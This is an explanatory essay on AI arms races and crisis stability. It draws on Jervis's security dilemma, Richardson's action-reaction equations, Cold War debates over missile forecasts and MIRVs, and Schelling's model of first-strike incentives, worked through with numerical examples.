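# Action and reaction in AI arms races, and how shared beliefs about offensive advantage weaken crisis stability

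## What do "arms race" and "crisis stability" mean when the technology is AI?

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up their weapons in response to one another. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first, even in a severe crisis. According to CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, the term "arms race" became prominent in the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European competitors were trying to outbuild each other in warships. "Crisis stability" comes from Cold War nuclear strategists. Politicians, military officers and company heads now apply this language to artificial intelligence, which it fits well in some respects and badly in others.

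Suppose two states are in a dispute over an island. Each has bought AI systems, and its generals expect that if they strike first, the systems will find the other's missile launchers, disrupt its communications and cripple its forces within an hour. Neither government wants a war. But each knows that the other has bought the same thing and heard the same advice, so waiting looks dangerous, especially if the other shows any sign of preparing. The fear is just as strong if the systems don't work, as long as both governments think they do.

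The two states reached this position in stages through an action-reaction dynamic, in which each bought its systems because the other was buying or because it expected the other to buy.

### The security dilemma

The example does not require anyone to have hostile aims. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard explanation, which is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Householders can bar their windows without endangering their neighbours, but states seldom have such an option. Britain before 1914 needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that large could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever Britain intended.

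The dilemma is worse at some times than at others, and Jervis traced much of the difference to two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, which is how easy attacking is compared with defending, given the technology and geography of the time. He split it into two questions. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defences to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike or to absorb the blow. The second question matters most in a crisis, and the first matters most for arms races, because where defence is cheap a state can restore its safety by spending less than its rival did, and the buying dies down.

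The other variable is distinguishability, meaning how easily outsiders can tell offensive from defensive uses of a technology, or military from civilian ones. Forts are easy to classify as defensive because they cannot advance into enemy territory. Russia's broad railway gauge was also defensive, since it hindered invaders' trains and would have hindered Russia's own trains if it had invaded. Tanks are harder to classify because they can lead an invasion or stop one. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought it hopeless to classify weapons this way because a weapon's character depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thought that went too far, since some cases are clear even if others are not. Where the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise each other, get warning when a neighbour starts to equip itself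 for conquest, and identify what to ban.

Crossing the two variables gives four possible worlds, each of which Jervis illustrated with a nuclear example.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles. | A security dilemma, but a milder one. Both sides rely on land-based missiles that are hard to destroy. |
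| **Offence and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Both sides rely on missile submarines that the other can hunt down. | Doubly stable. Both sides rely on missile submarines that nobody can find. |

In the doubly dangerous world, even a state that is content with what it has will behave like an aggressor, because attacking is the best way to keep it. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this. He thought most of history looked more like the milder dilemma, in which fortifications usually hold and states do not have to react quickly, although the armies behind the fortifications could also attack. When offence has the advantage but is easy to recognise, a peaceful state can show good faith by not buying offensive weapons, but it may still attack first if the advantage is large enough.

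### Crises, build-ups and two kinds of first attack

Arms race stability is a condition in which neither side has a strong reason to build more or newer weapons. The nuclear policy analyst Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, treats arms race instability and crisis instability as products of the same fear on different timescales. A state that fears a nuclear first strike can fire within minutes, put its forces on alert within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. In October 1969, during a border crisis with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao ordered a nuclear alert because he feared an imminent Soviet attack. In 1962 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev authorised a major build-up of long-range forces, apparently in good part because he doubted that his existing ones would survive. Acton's definitions cover perceived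 incentives as well as real ones.

Critics have long objected that wars arise from politics and that the make-up of the two arsenals is rarely decisive. Acton concedes this but makes the narrower claim that once a dispute has become dangerous, for whatever reason, it is much better if neither side feels pressure to use nuclear weapons because it thinks the other is about to.

A government that acts on that thought makes a pre-emptive attack, which is an attack launched because the other side seems about to strike. The usual example is Israel's air strike on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian divisions were massed in Sinai. A government makes a preventive attack because it expects the other side to be much stronger later and prefers to act now. Israel did this in 1981 when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, as Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon.

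Pre-emption makes sense only where there is a first-strike advantage, meaning that a state fares better in a war if it strikes first than if its rival does. Prevention can happen outside a crisis, and requires only that a state fear where a trend is heading. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist Karl Mueller considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to a race to build advanced AI. The case of the two states with the island is closer to pre-emption.

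### Why a secure second strike calms a crisis

A disarming first strike destroys or disables an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. The remedy is a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that could still retaliate after an attack.

Owning bombs does not guarantee this. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that aggression would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Wohlstetter (1958) replied that even if the ten bombers stood at ten separate, heavily sheltered sites, any given one would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. Deterrence depends on the force that would be left after an attack and on whether it could still be used. Someone must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through, and the weapons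 must then reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences and destroy targets that may themselves be sheltered.

When both sides can do all this, whichever strikes first will be destroyed in return, and waiting carries little risk. Neither side has to treat an ambiguous radar echo as its last chance to fire. Jervis treated this situation as equivalent to one in which the defence has the advantage, even though nobody can defend a city against nuclear attack.

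This reverses the ordinary meanings of "offensive" and "defensive." A state that could shield its cities with anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles, would no longer have to fear retaliation, so its rival has good reason to see these seemingly defensive weapons as a threat. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) are several warheads on one missile, each with its own target. They let one missile destroy several of the rival's missiles on the ground, which brings back the advantage of striking first. Jervis warned that if both sides came to rely on land-based missiles with MIRVs, they could recreate the doubly dangerous world.

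Much of the worry about AI and nuclear war is about whether a country's nuclear forces could still survive a first strike, receive the order to retaliate and get through missile defences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers, threaten command systems or enable a missile defence to stop every incoming warhead. It also reports serious doubts about whether AI could do these things.

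### What is different about AI

Governments can count battleships in good enough photographs, but AI is software, and a computer hall looks much the same from outside whatever its machines are running. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting" and that the available measurements of what AI systems can do are imprecise and frequently wrong. Two governments with the same evidence may well disagree about who is ahead.

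AI is also general-purpose. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two political scientists writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, compare it to electricity, which was never itself a weapon but changed both armies and civilian life. A drone network for monitoring crops could, with small adjustments, scout a battlefield or carry out strikes, and they expect AI to cut such conversions from months to hours. This makes inspection awkward. International inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces, but to check an AI model they would probably need to see its algorithms, training data and planned uses, which governments and companies want to keep secret.

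Distinguishability is therefore low, but Vaynman and Volpe think it could change, and they cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed their intercontinental missiles and their space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos and the launchers stood in the open, because officials had wanted the missiles to survive an attack and the launchers to lift heavy loads. Governments could similarly insist on separate hardware or technical watermarks for military AI. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because neither superpower had to be persuaded to put its missiles in silos, whereas separating military AI would mean giving up some of the convenience of commercial software.

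Companies build most AI technology, which is very different from the nuclear case. Firms advertise their progress to customers and investors, and Vaynman and Volpe expect this to keep major breakthroughs fairly visible. But they also note that extensive commercial activity makes military work easier to hide, and that rivals know this.

This places AI in the upper row of Jervis's table, where offence and defence look alike. It is harder to choose the column, which depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage. James Fearon, another contributor to the same volume, points out that if AI gets much better at breaking into computer systems, it should also get much better at finding and fixing their vulnerabilities, with no clear net effect.

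### Three things people call an AI arms race

One article cited in that volume identified five separate AI "races" between the United States and China. Three senses of the phrase matter for war and stability.

The term "arms race" is closest to its original meaning when armed forces adopt AI for drones, targeting, intelligence and cyber operations. Even then, it is an awkward fit. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI makes up roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He sees a competition to adopt AI, which he thinks the armed force with the right organisational culture will win, and he disputes that it is a spending race.

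A second contest is over who first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which is far more capable than people in nearly every field. The stake is a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large and lasting enough for one state to impose its will on its rivals. Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, sounds like a claim of this kind. A state that falls behind in drones can hope to catch up, but leaders who believe in decisive advantage may think that second place in this contest is permanent. That belief gives the strongest motive for a preventive attack.

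The term "arms race" also covers commercial rivalry, in which firms and national economies compete for customers, chips and growth. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) criticises the military metaphor for treating a source of broad economic growth as a zero-sum contest. Lawfare quotes the leader of an American technology trade group who used the metaphor to defend a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, calling it important "in the race against China". The Lawfare article objects that a race has a finish line and AI competition has none. This objection is strongest against the commercial and military senses, because people who expect a decisive advantage from AGI do think there is a finish line.

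The same companies, chips and models are involved in all three contests, so the senses of "arms race" overlap in practice. Mark Zuckerberg, who heads the technology company Meta, wrote in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which combines business and foreign policy aims. Katja Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* distinguishes between racing and being in a situation where racing is the best move, a difference that the vocabulary tends to obscure. Many people may be building AI as fast as they can because they have misjudged their situation, when speed is not the best move even on purely selfish grounds.

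### What the technology can do and what leaders believe

States have been wrong before about who was ahead. In the late 1950s, leading American experts were convinced the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and pushed for an all-out effort to close the "missile gap". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* reports that, according to a 1961 American intelligence estimate, the United States was ahead, with about forty such missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

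Jervis put early twentieth-century Europe in his table twice, which shows how much beliefs matter. Its leaders' beliefs placed it close to the doubly dangerous world, but it could have been the doubly stable one if they had understood what trenches and the machine guns they already owned could do. Mistaken beliefs can also reduce the danger. Jervis thought the 1950s would have been more hazardous if the superpowers had understood how vulnerable their own forces were, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

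States can misjudge a rival's AI more easily than its missiles, which a spy plane could eventually photograph. The AI researcher Missy Cummings, cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, has warned that a state could fake an AI advance fairly easily and lead its rivals into an expensive attempt to match something unachievable. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that in a crisis, even groundless fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack. Mueller goes furthest, arguing that decision-makers' beliefs about the pace of progress towards AGI matter more for deterrence and stability than the actual pace. He would like the leading state to avoid overselling the technology's military potential while its rival is nervous. But he concedes that the US government has relatively little influence on these beliefs compared with companies and individuals who have strong reasons to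 promote the technology to attract investment.

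## How does an arms race feed on itself, and when does it level off?

A government that fears a rival's weapons usually buys more of its own, which gives the rival more to fear. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described this loop with a pair of equations, the best-known version of which was published posthumously in 1960. The equations are crude, but they give an exact answer to why some races level off and others keep accelerating.

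### Richardson's equations

Call one state's stock of arms *x* and its rival's *y*. In Richardson's model, the state's own stock changes each year by

*ky* − *ax* + *g*

Here *k* is how strongly the state reacts to each unit of arms its rival holds, and *a* is how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it. The last term, *g*, is standing grievance, which makes the state arm regardless of how much its rival has. The rival's equation has the same form, with its own values of *k*, *a* and *g*.

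If the two states are exactly alike, *x* and *y* are always equal, and the yearly change in each is *g* − (*a* − *k*)*x*. Buying stops when this change reaches zero, at *x* = *g*/(*a* − *k*).

Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *g* is 1. If neither state reacted to the other, grievance alone would lead each to settle at 2 units. Each settles at 5 units when *k* is 0.3 and at 10 when *k* is 0.4, so a small rise in reactivity doubles both arsenals. When *k* is 0.6, each extra unit on the other side prompts more buying than the cost of an extra unit at home discourages, so both arsenals grow without limit.

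| Strength of reaction (*k*) | Arms after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 15.9 | 57.3 | 164.5 | none |

These figures assume that both sides start with nothing and adjust once a year. In the third year the three pairs hold 2.4, 2.7 and 3.3 units, and an observer would struggle to pick out the runaway race from these totals alone. It is the only one in which each year's addition is larger than the last.

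When *k* is smaller than *a*, the race always levels off, and grievance determines at what level. When *k* is larger, the outcome can depend heavily on where the race starts. For example, if the two reactive states have some goodwill, so that *g* is −1, they will disarm completely if they start with 9 units each but race without limit if they start with 11.

### Forecasts, worst cases and delays

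The states in this model have no foresight. *Arms Race*, an encyclopedia entry, describes them as reacting to each other "as automatons". Real governments have to look ahead, because a new missile or submarine takes years to build and will face whatever forces the rival has by then. In February 1962 the Pentagon was forecasting how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have in mid-1967. So the *y* in a real government's equation is a forecast, which can be wrong.

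Planners often err on the side of caution deliberately. McNamara, the American defence secretary, said in *Mutual Deterrence* (1967) that "security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". Five years earlier he had told President Kennedy privately that he would take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it", according to a transcript that Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014).

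Richardson's equations can be used to calculate the effect of such a habit. In the calm pair, each state has a *k* of 0.3 and holds 5 units. If one state, out of caution, doubles whatever it would otherwise have required, its *k* rises to 0.6 and its *g* to 2. The race still levels off, because a plateau requires the product of the two *k*s to be less than the product of the two *a*s, and 0.18 is less than 0.25. But it now levels off at about 23 units for the cautious state and 16 for its rival. If both states double their requirements, the product of the *k*s is 0.36 and the race never levels off, even though neither state has become more hostile.

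Delay adds a different problem, because a state may still be responding to a threat that has already changed. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a reaction time to a more elaborate version of the equations. When the system loses stability, the result can be either a "chronic arms race" that cycles through growing power, economic strain, détente and new fear, or a "powder keg", in which power grows out of control.

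Forecasting, caution and delay can turn a rumour about a rival's programme into a real programme at home. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, gave an example in a reply that accompanied Wohlstetter's *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974). He recalled that in the early 1960s the Americans expected the Soviets to deploy some 2,000 long-range ABM interceptors and another 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. The expectation had some basis, since the Soviets had designed a system called Griffon to hit both aircraft and missiles, and had shown the tests on television. Partly to be sure of getting through these defences, the United States decided to put MIRVs on its Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles. By 1974 the Soviets had deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. They had built about as many anti-aircraft missiles as the Americans had predicted, so the forecast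 was wrong mainly about what the missiles were for, another example of the distinguishability problem.

Morton Halperin, another former defence official, and Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists gave the dates in their own reply. In his 1967 statement to Congress, McNamara told planners to assume that missile defences would surround the major Soviet cities by the early 1970s, and he repeated this in his 1968 statement. Within a year, almost all intelligence analysts had accepted that Tallinn, one of the two suspect systems, could not intercept missiles. The other never spread beyond Moscow. The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970 anyway, and by 1974 the Soviets were testing their own.

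Nitze thought the Soviets had given up on Griffon's missile-defence role because they could see that it would not stop MIRVs. If so, the American reaction helped to cancel the programme that had provoked it, and the forecast was wrong partly because the United States had acted on it.

### McNamara and Rathjens

By September 1967 McNamara's position was very different from the advice he had given Kennedy. Speaking to newspaper editors and publishers in San Francisco on the 18th, he argued that each superpower's build-up triggers a response from the other, whatever either intends, and that even "realistically potential actions" can trigger one. "It is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race," he said. He put the number of American nuclear weapons on alert at more than 2,200, and said 400 would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.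 The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records that he thought a heavy American missile defence would only lead the Soviets to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out, though in the same speech he announced a light defence against China.

George Rathjens, an MIT scientist who had served on defence advisory panels, developed the idea in *The Dynamics of the Arms Race*, published in Scientific American in April 1969. He mainly blamed uncertainty. In passages that Arms Control Wonk quotes, he wanted to break the "action-reaction chains that seem to drive the arms race", and thought this required reducing each side's uncertainty about the other's capabilities and intentions. Otherwise, the latest American and Soviet decisions might leave both countries less secure.

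A state that only needs to be able to destroy a certain number of cities in retaliation needs about the same number of warheads even if its rival buys more missiles, whereas a state that wants to destroy those missiles needs more warheads every time the rival adds to them. Wohlstetter traces this argument to a group of US Navy analysts, who estimated in 1957 that retaliating against cities would take no more than 1,000 megatons and attacking Soviet forces would take 10,000 or more. In Richardson's terms, the choice of target helps set *k*. Two states that want only a secure second strike, and already have one, have little reason to react to each other's purchases unless those purchases threaten it.

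In a 1958 study, the National Planning Association supposed that the Soviets would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and that the West might then want half a million missiles to destroy the Soviet ones. Wohlstetter pointed out that half a million missiles would have cost more than the entire American national product, and he was surely right that a government would have given up on the aim long before then. Richardson's *a* is a constant, but in practice the drag of cost gets stronger as arms take more money from everything else a government wants to do.

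### Wohlstetter's case against the spiral

Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, found that the United States rarely overestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would deploy. Many supporters of the action-reaction account had believed that it regularly overestimated Soviet forces and then overbuilt to match. Wohlstetter compared 51 long-range predictions from the defence secretary's annual statements for 1962 to 1972 with what the Soviets had deployed by the predicted dates. Each prediction was a range. The bottom of the range was never too high, the middle was too high twice, and the top was too high only nine times. For intercontinental missiles, the middle of the range averaged two-thirds of the true figure. If we count only missiles that the Soviets had yet to start building, the real increase was three times what the Pentagon expected.

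Wohlstetter's spending figures fit the theory just as poorly. In constant 1974 dollars, the American budget for strategic forces fell from more than $19 billion in its peak years between 1956 and 1961 to $6.77 billion in 1974. The total explosive power of the American stockpile had once been two and a half times its 1972 level. Soviet spending rose steadily, roughly in line with the Soviet economy. He thought that calling this a "race" stretched the word, since the two parties were moving in different directions.

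Wohlstetter also attacked the logic of the action-reaction theory. A large threat can discourage a response by making it look futile, as McNamara's reasoning about heavy missile defence illustrates, while a small one can encourage a response. For example, the United States spent heavily on air defences in the 1950s partly because planners underestimated how soon they would have to face rockets. Wohlstetter wrote that the action-reaction phenomenon is "simply a portentous tautology" if "reaction" covers doing more, doing less and doing nothing.

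Halperin and Stone replied that Wohlstetter had chosen his evidence selectively. He had counted launchers, which the Pentagon had indeed underestimated. But it had overestimated Soviet missile defences, the arrival of Soviet MIRVs and the pace of the Chinese missile programme, and those were the forecasts officials had used to justify American MIRVs and ABMs. Halperin and Stone added that secret estimates are a poor guide to the political mood, because officials can make a small threat look large by choosing which secrets to release.

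Wohlstetter's numbers refute the claims that the United States always overestimated and that its strategic spending was spiralling upwards. They are weaker evidence that the two sides were not reacting to each other. In Richardson's model a state responds to the size of its rival's arsenal, so a state that is far behind will build while the leader cuts. If one state in the calm pair starts at 10 units and the other at 2, the leader sheds 3.4 units in the first year and the laggard adds 3, although both follow the same rule. The Soviet Union was well behind in the early 1960s. Wohlstetter himself described the American shift from gravity bombs to missiles as basically a response to Soviet air defences, which is also a reaction, but in the kind of weapon rather than the amount spent. The argument continues over American plans to modernise nuclear forces. The National Institute for Public Policy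 (NIPP, 2021), a hawkish American institute, complains that critics still assume, with little knowledge of the Cold War record, that other states will hold back if the United States does.

### Momentum from inside

Two rivals' arsenals can also grow together when neither is paying much attention to the other. McNamara gave this alternative explanation in his own speech, describing a "mad momentum intrinsic to the development of all new nuclear weaponry". He meant that once a weapon works, pressure comes from many directions to buy far more of it than is prudent. Congressman Les Aspin went further in 1974, saying that the Pentagon's real competition was between the Army and the Navy, and never with the Soviet Union. Contractors want orders, legislators want factories in their districts, and candidates want an issue. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960, and the columnist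 Joseph Alsop thought it had won him votes.

Wohlstetter did not dispute that bureaucracies matter, but he saw no reason why they should always push spending up. Other departments compete for the same money, and the Pentagon cancelled many projects after spending heavily on them, including a nuclear-powered aircraft it had pursued for ten years.

The two explanations are hard to separate because the people who want a weapon often help write the forecast. McNamara recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the missile gap came from two different estimates of the same balance, one by the CIA and one by the Air Force. The Air Force would have operated any new land-based intercontinental missiles. Officials may cite a foreign threat because they believe in it, because it helps with the budget committee, or for both reasons.

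Several kinds of evidence can help show whether a government was reacting to its rival. One is what the government knew about the rival's programme when it approved its own. Deployment dates are misleading because the decision may have been made five or ten years earlier. Another is whether the weapon counters something specific on the other side. Extra warheads are a sensible response to interceptors, but a weapon with no obvious counterpart is more likely to have been built because a laboratory or military service wanted it. Private papers are better evidence of motive than public speeches. It also matters whether both sides were responding to an outside event, as when American spending rose sharply after the Korean War broke out.

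Reaction and internal momentum are easiest to tell apart when a government learns that a threat is smaller than it thought. A government that is reacting should then cut back, while a programme that runs on internal momentum will carry on and acquire a new justification. American MIRVs look like a reaction by their timing and purpose, but much more like momentum from about 1969, when the programme went ahead even though the Tallinn scare had collapsed. A rival's response to restraint provides another test. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, observed that the Soviets built up both when the Americans built up and when the Americans slowed down. That suggests Soviet internal momentum, although a state that was catching up would look the same for a while.

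### Do arms races lead to war?

Wohlstetter complained that nobody had convincingly explained how a spiral of spending would lead to war. Political scientists have studied whether it does. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, looked at serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, he multiplied the estimated growth rates of the two sides' military spending beforehand, so that the result would be high only if both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed such a race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

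Wallace's gap of 82 per cent to 4 per cent is suspiciously wide, and critics soon found reasons for it. According to Miller's (2025) summary, nobody could replicate Wallace's index, it probably counted some build-ups in which only one side was arming, and much of the result came from splitting the two world wars into many separate pairs of states. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, recoded the disputes from 1816 to 1970 and found that only 25 per cent of those that followed a mutual build-up became wars. Almost 77 per cent of the wars had no such build-up before them. He concluded that there was no apparent relationship between mutual build-ups and escalation to war.

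Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then combined the competing measures and lists of disputes, and found a positive relationship between arms races and escalation to war whichever ones she used. The relationship held when she removed the contested pairs from the world wars. In one test using Diehl's own measure of an arms race, 14 of 53 disputes with a race became wars (26 per cent), compared with 17 of 204 without one (8 per cent). The pattern is similar in Miller's newer data on 2,324 confrontations between rivals, where 20 of the 95 that followed a mutual build-up became wars (21 per cent), compared with 180 of the other 2,229 (8 per cent). Miller warns that he is still adjusting the measure.

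A dispute between two states that have been arming against each other is roughly three times as likely to become a war as other disputes. But about three-quarters of these disputes did not become wars, and in Miller's data nine wars in ten had no mutual build-up before them. The samples also start from disputes, so they leave out any arms race that never produced one. Miller thinks it is a lot to expect patterns drawn from battleships, or even from nuclear weapons, to hold today.

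None of this establishes that the arms caused the wars. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) called for tests to distinguish whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if, for example, a territorial dispute caused both the build-up and the war. Miller's view is closer to an indirect link, in which build-ups deepen mistrust, strengthen hawks at home and close off peaceful ways to settle a dispute that was already serious.

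In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks whether arming was the state's best available policy. If its rival really is dangerous, a build-up may be the best of several bad options, even allowing for the war it might provoke, and it would be a mistake to blame the race for that war. The races that make war unnecessarily likely are the "suboptimal" ones, in which a state arms although its situation does not call for it. Applying this test requires judging what a government could reasonably have believed at the time. The American decision to develop MIRVs was defensible in 1967, when nobody could rule out a large Soviet missile defence. It was much harder to defend two years later, unless Nitze was right that the prospect of those warheads had persuaded the Soviets not to build such a defence.

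## Why does a shared belief in offensive advantage give each side a reason to strike first?

Most disputes that follow an arms race end without a war. But a build-up can leave both sides with forces that seem to give an advantage to whoever uses them first. In a crisis, this can lead two governments to attack each other even though both would prefer peace.

### Schelling's burglar

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether fear alone could give each side a reason to strike first. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which introduces the problem with a burglary. A householder hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder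 can work this out, which gives him a reason to shoot before the burglar does. Each further guess about what the other man is thinking seems to add another reason to shoot.

Schelling asked whether two rational people could reason their way into a gunfight like this. He first found that they could not, at least if both know the basic risks. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being caught by surprise −0.5. He also gave each side some chance of attacking when it should not, through madness, error or a hidden taste for war. If that chance is 20 per cent on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both wait. If it is 80 per cent, both attack for certain. The switch comes at 50 per cent. Below that, the householder has no good reason to shoot, the burglar knows this, and neither has anything to fear beyond the original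 risk.

Fear did multiply when Schelling changed the set-up so that fear affected how likely each side was to attack by mistake. In the simplest case, nerves make a frightened householder more likely to fire by accident. The burglar sees the householder's hand shaking and gets more frightened too, so the risk rises on both sides.

Warning systems can produce the same spiral even if nobody panics. A radar crew has to decide whether a faint echo is a bomber or a seagull. If their orders require less evidence before retaliating, they are less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to start a war over a false alarm. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly require less evidence. That makes an accidental attack on its rival more likely, so the rival has reason to require less evidence too. Depending on how strongly each side reacts to the other, these adjustments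 either level off or keep escalating.

Both sides would be safer if they agreed to demand more evidence before striking, but it would be hard to check that either side was doing so. Inspectors can examine a radar dish, but they can't easily check how long its crew will wait to be sure, because that depends on the crew's orders and on what risks their government will accept in an emergency.

### How likely must an attack be?

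Suppose peace is worth 0 to each of the two states in dispute over an island. A state loses *S* if it strikes first, *B* if both strike at once, and *R* if its rival strikes first. All three losses are greater than 0, so neither state wants a war. Let *p* be one government's estimate of the chance that the other will attack.

If the government waits, its expected loss is *pR*. If it strikes, its expected loss is *pB* + (1 − *p*)*S*, because there is a chance *p* that the rival was attacking anyway. Striking is the smaller loss when

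*p* > *S* / (*S* + *R* − *B*)

*S* is the loss from starting a war that would not otherwise have happened. *R* − *B* is the loss from not striking first when an attack was coming. Schelling gave an equivalent rule, which compares the loss from wrongly attacking with the loss from wrongly failing to attack.

| What the government believes | *S* | *B* | *R* | It strikes if the chance of attack is above |
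|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking first helps somewhat | 40 | 60 | 100 | 50% |
| Striking first helps enormously | 10 | 60 | 150 | 10% |
| The rival gains nothing by going first | 40 | 60 | 60 | never |

In the top row, a wrong decision leaves the government 40 worse off whether it strikes or waits, so it should strike only if an attack is more likely than not. In the middle row, an unnecessary first strike leaves it only 10 worse off, while waiting when an attack is coming leaves it 90 worse off than striking first. It should therefore strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 10 per cent, as it easily could during a bad crisis. In the bottom row, *R* equals *B*, so even a government that was certain of an attack would gain nothing by striking first.

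A secure second strike raises the threshold in this formula by adding the same heavy loss to every kind of war. If retaliation adds 90 to each figure in the middle row, they become 100, 150 and 240, and the threshold rises from 10 per cent to 53 per cent. If an attack is coming, going first still saves the state as much as before, but the loss from an unnecessary war is now ten times as large. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) goes further and identifies conditions under which a crisis is completely stable even though striking first has an advantage.

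### Why the belief does most harm when both sides hold it

A government's own belief about the advantage of striking first sets its threshold, the chance of being attacked above which it would strike first. Its view of what the rival believes affects its estimate of *p*, the actual chance of being attacked. The worst case requires the government both to believe that striking first gives an advantage and to think its rival believes the same.

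Suppose both island states hold the beliefs in the middle row, and each thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other will attack through malice or accident. That is below the 10 per cent threshold for striking first, so both wait. Then one government starts to suspect that the other has panicked and is about to pre-empt. If it puts the chance of panic at only a little over 5 per cent, the total chance of an attack passes 10 per cent and it should strike. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it would have to put the chance of panic at about 47 per cent before it should strike.

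Now suppose only one side believes in the lightning strike. The other thinks that going first achieves nothing, as in the bottom row, so it has no motive to pre-empt. If the believer knows this, it faces only the 5 per cent risk of malice or accident, and it waits. It might still attack because it wants the island, or because the risk of an accident rises above its low threshold. But its fear doesn't make the other side more likely to attack, because the other side won't attack out of fear.

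But the believer has to know what its rival thinks. If the sceptical state's generals privately consider AI targeting useless but boast about it in public, the believer will probably take the boasts seriously. The boasts raise its estimate of *R*, because the rival's first strike now looks more damaging, and of *p*, because a state with such a weapon has a reason to use it early.

A state can therefore benefit from reassuring its rival, even at some sacrifice to itself. Schelling thought that a state should visibly reduce its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even pay to improve its enemy's warning system, if this removed the enemy's reason to pre-empt. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because they can't do business until he has it. He also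 warned that some improvements to a warning system would backfire by encouraging both sides to react to weaker evidence.

### Two stable outcomes

An equilibrium is a situation in which neither side would do better by changing its behaviour alone. In this game, mutual waiting is an equilibrium, because a state that strikes while the other waits loses *S* instead of nothing. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because a state that is sure its rival will strike loses *R* by waiting and only *B* by striking. The weapons and possible losses are the same in both equilibria, which differ only in what each state expects the other to do.

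Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, doubted that this causes many wars. He argued that if two governments both want peace and need only be sure of each other, they can talk, and it seems far-fetched that they would fail to coordinate. He is right about that case, but later models suggest that even a little doubt makes the problem much harder.

Each side may be unsure how the other reads the situation. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models two groups that repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack. When both know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last if neither would gain by attacking a peaceful neighbour. The harm a group would suffer if its neighbour attacked first makes no difference. The paper then gives each group a slightly different estimate of the value of peace. A group that is undecided now has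 to worry that the other's estimate may be a little lower, and it can do no better than assume the other is equally likely to attack or stay peaceful. The harm from being attacked first therefore affects its choice, even if the estimates are almost perfect.

Peace survives these small doubts only if *S* is larger than *R* − *B*, that is, only if the threshold is above 50 per cent. In the top row of the table, the threshold is exactly 50 per cent. In the middle row it is far lower, so peace between two states with those beliefs depends on a confidence in each other that a small misunderstanding could destroy.

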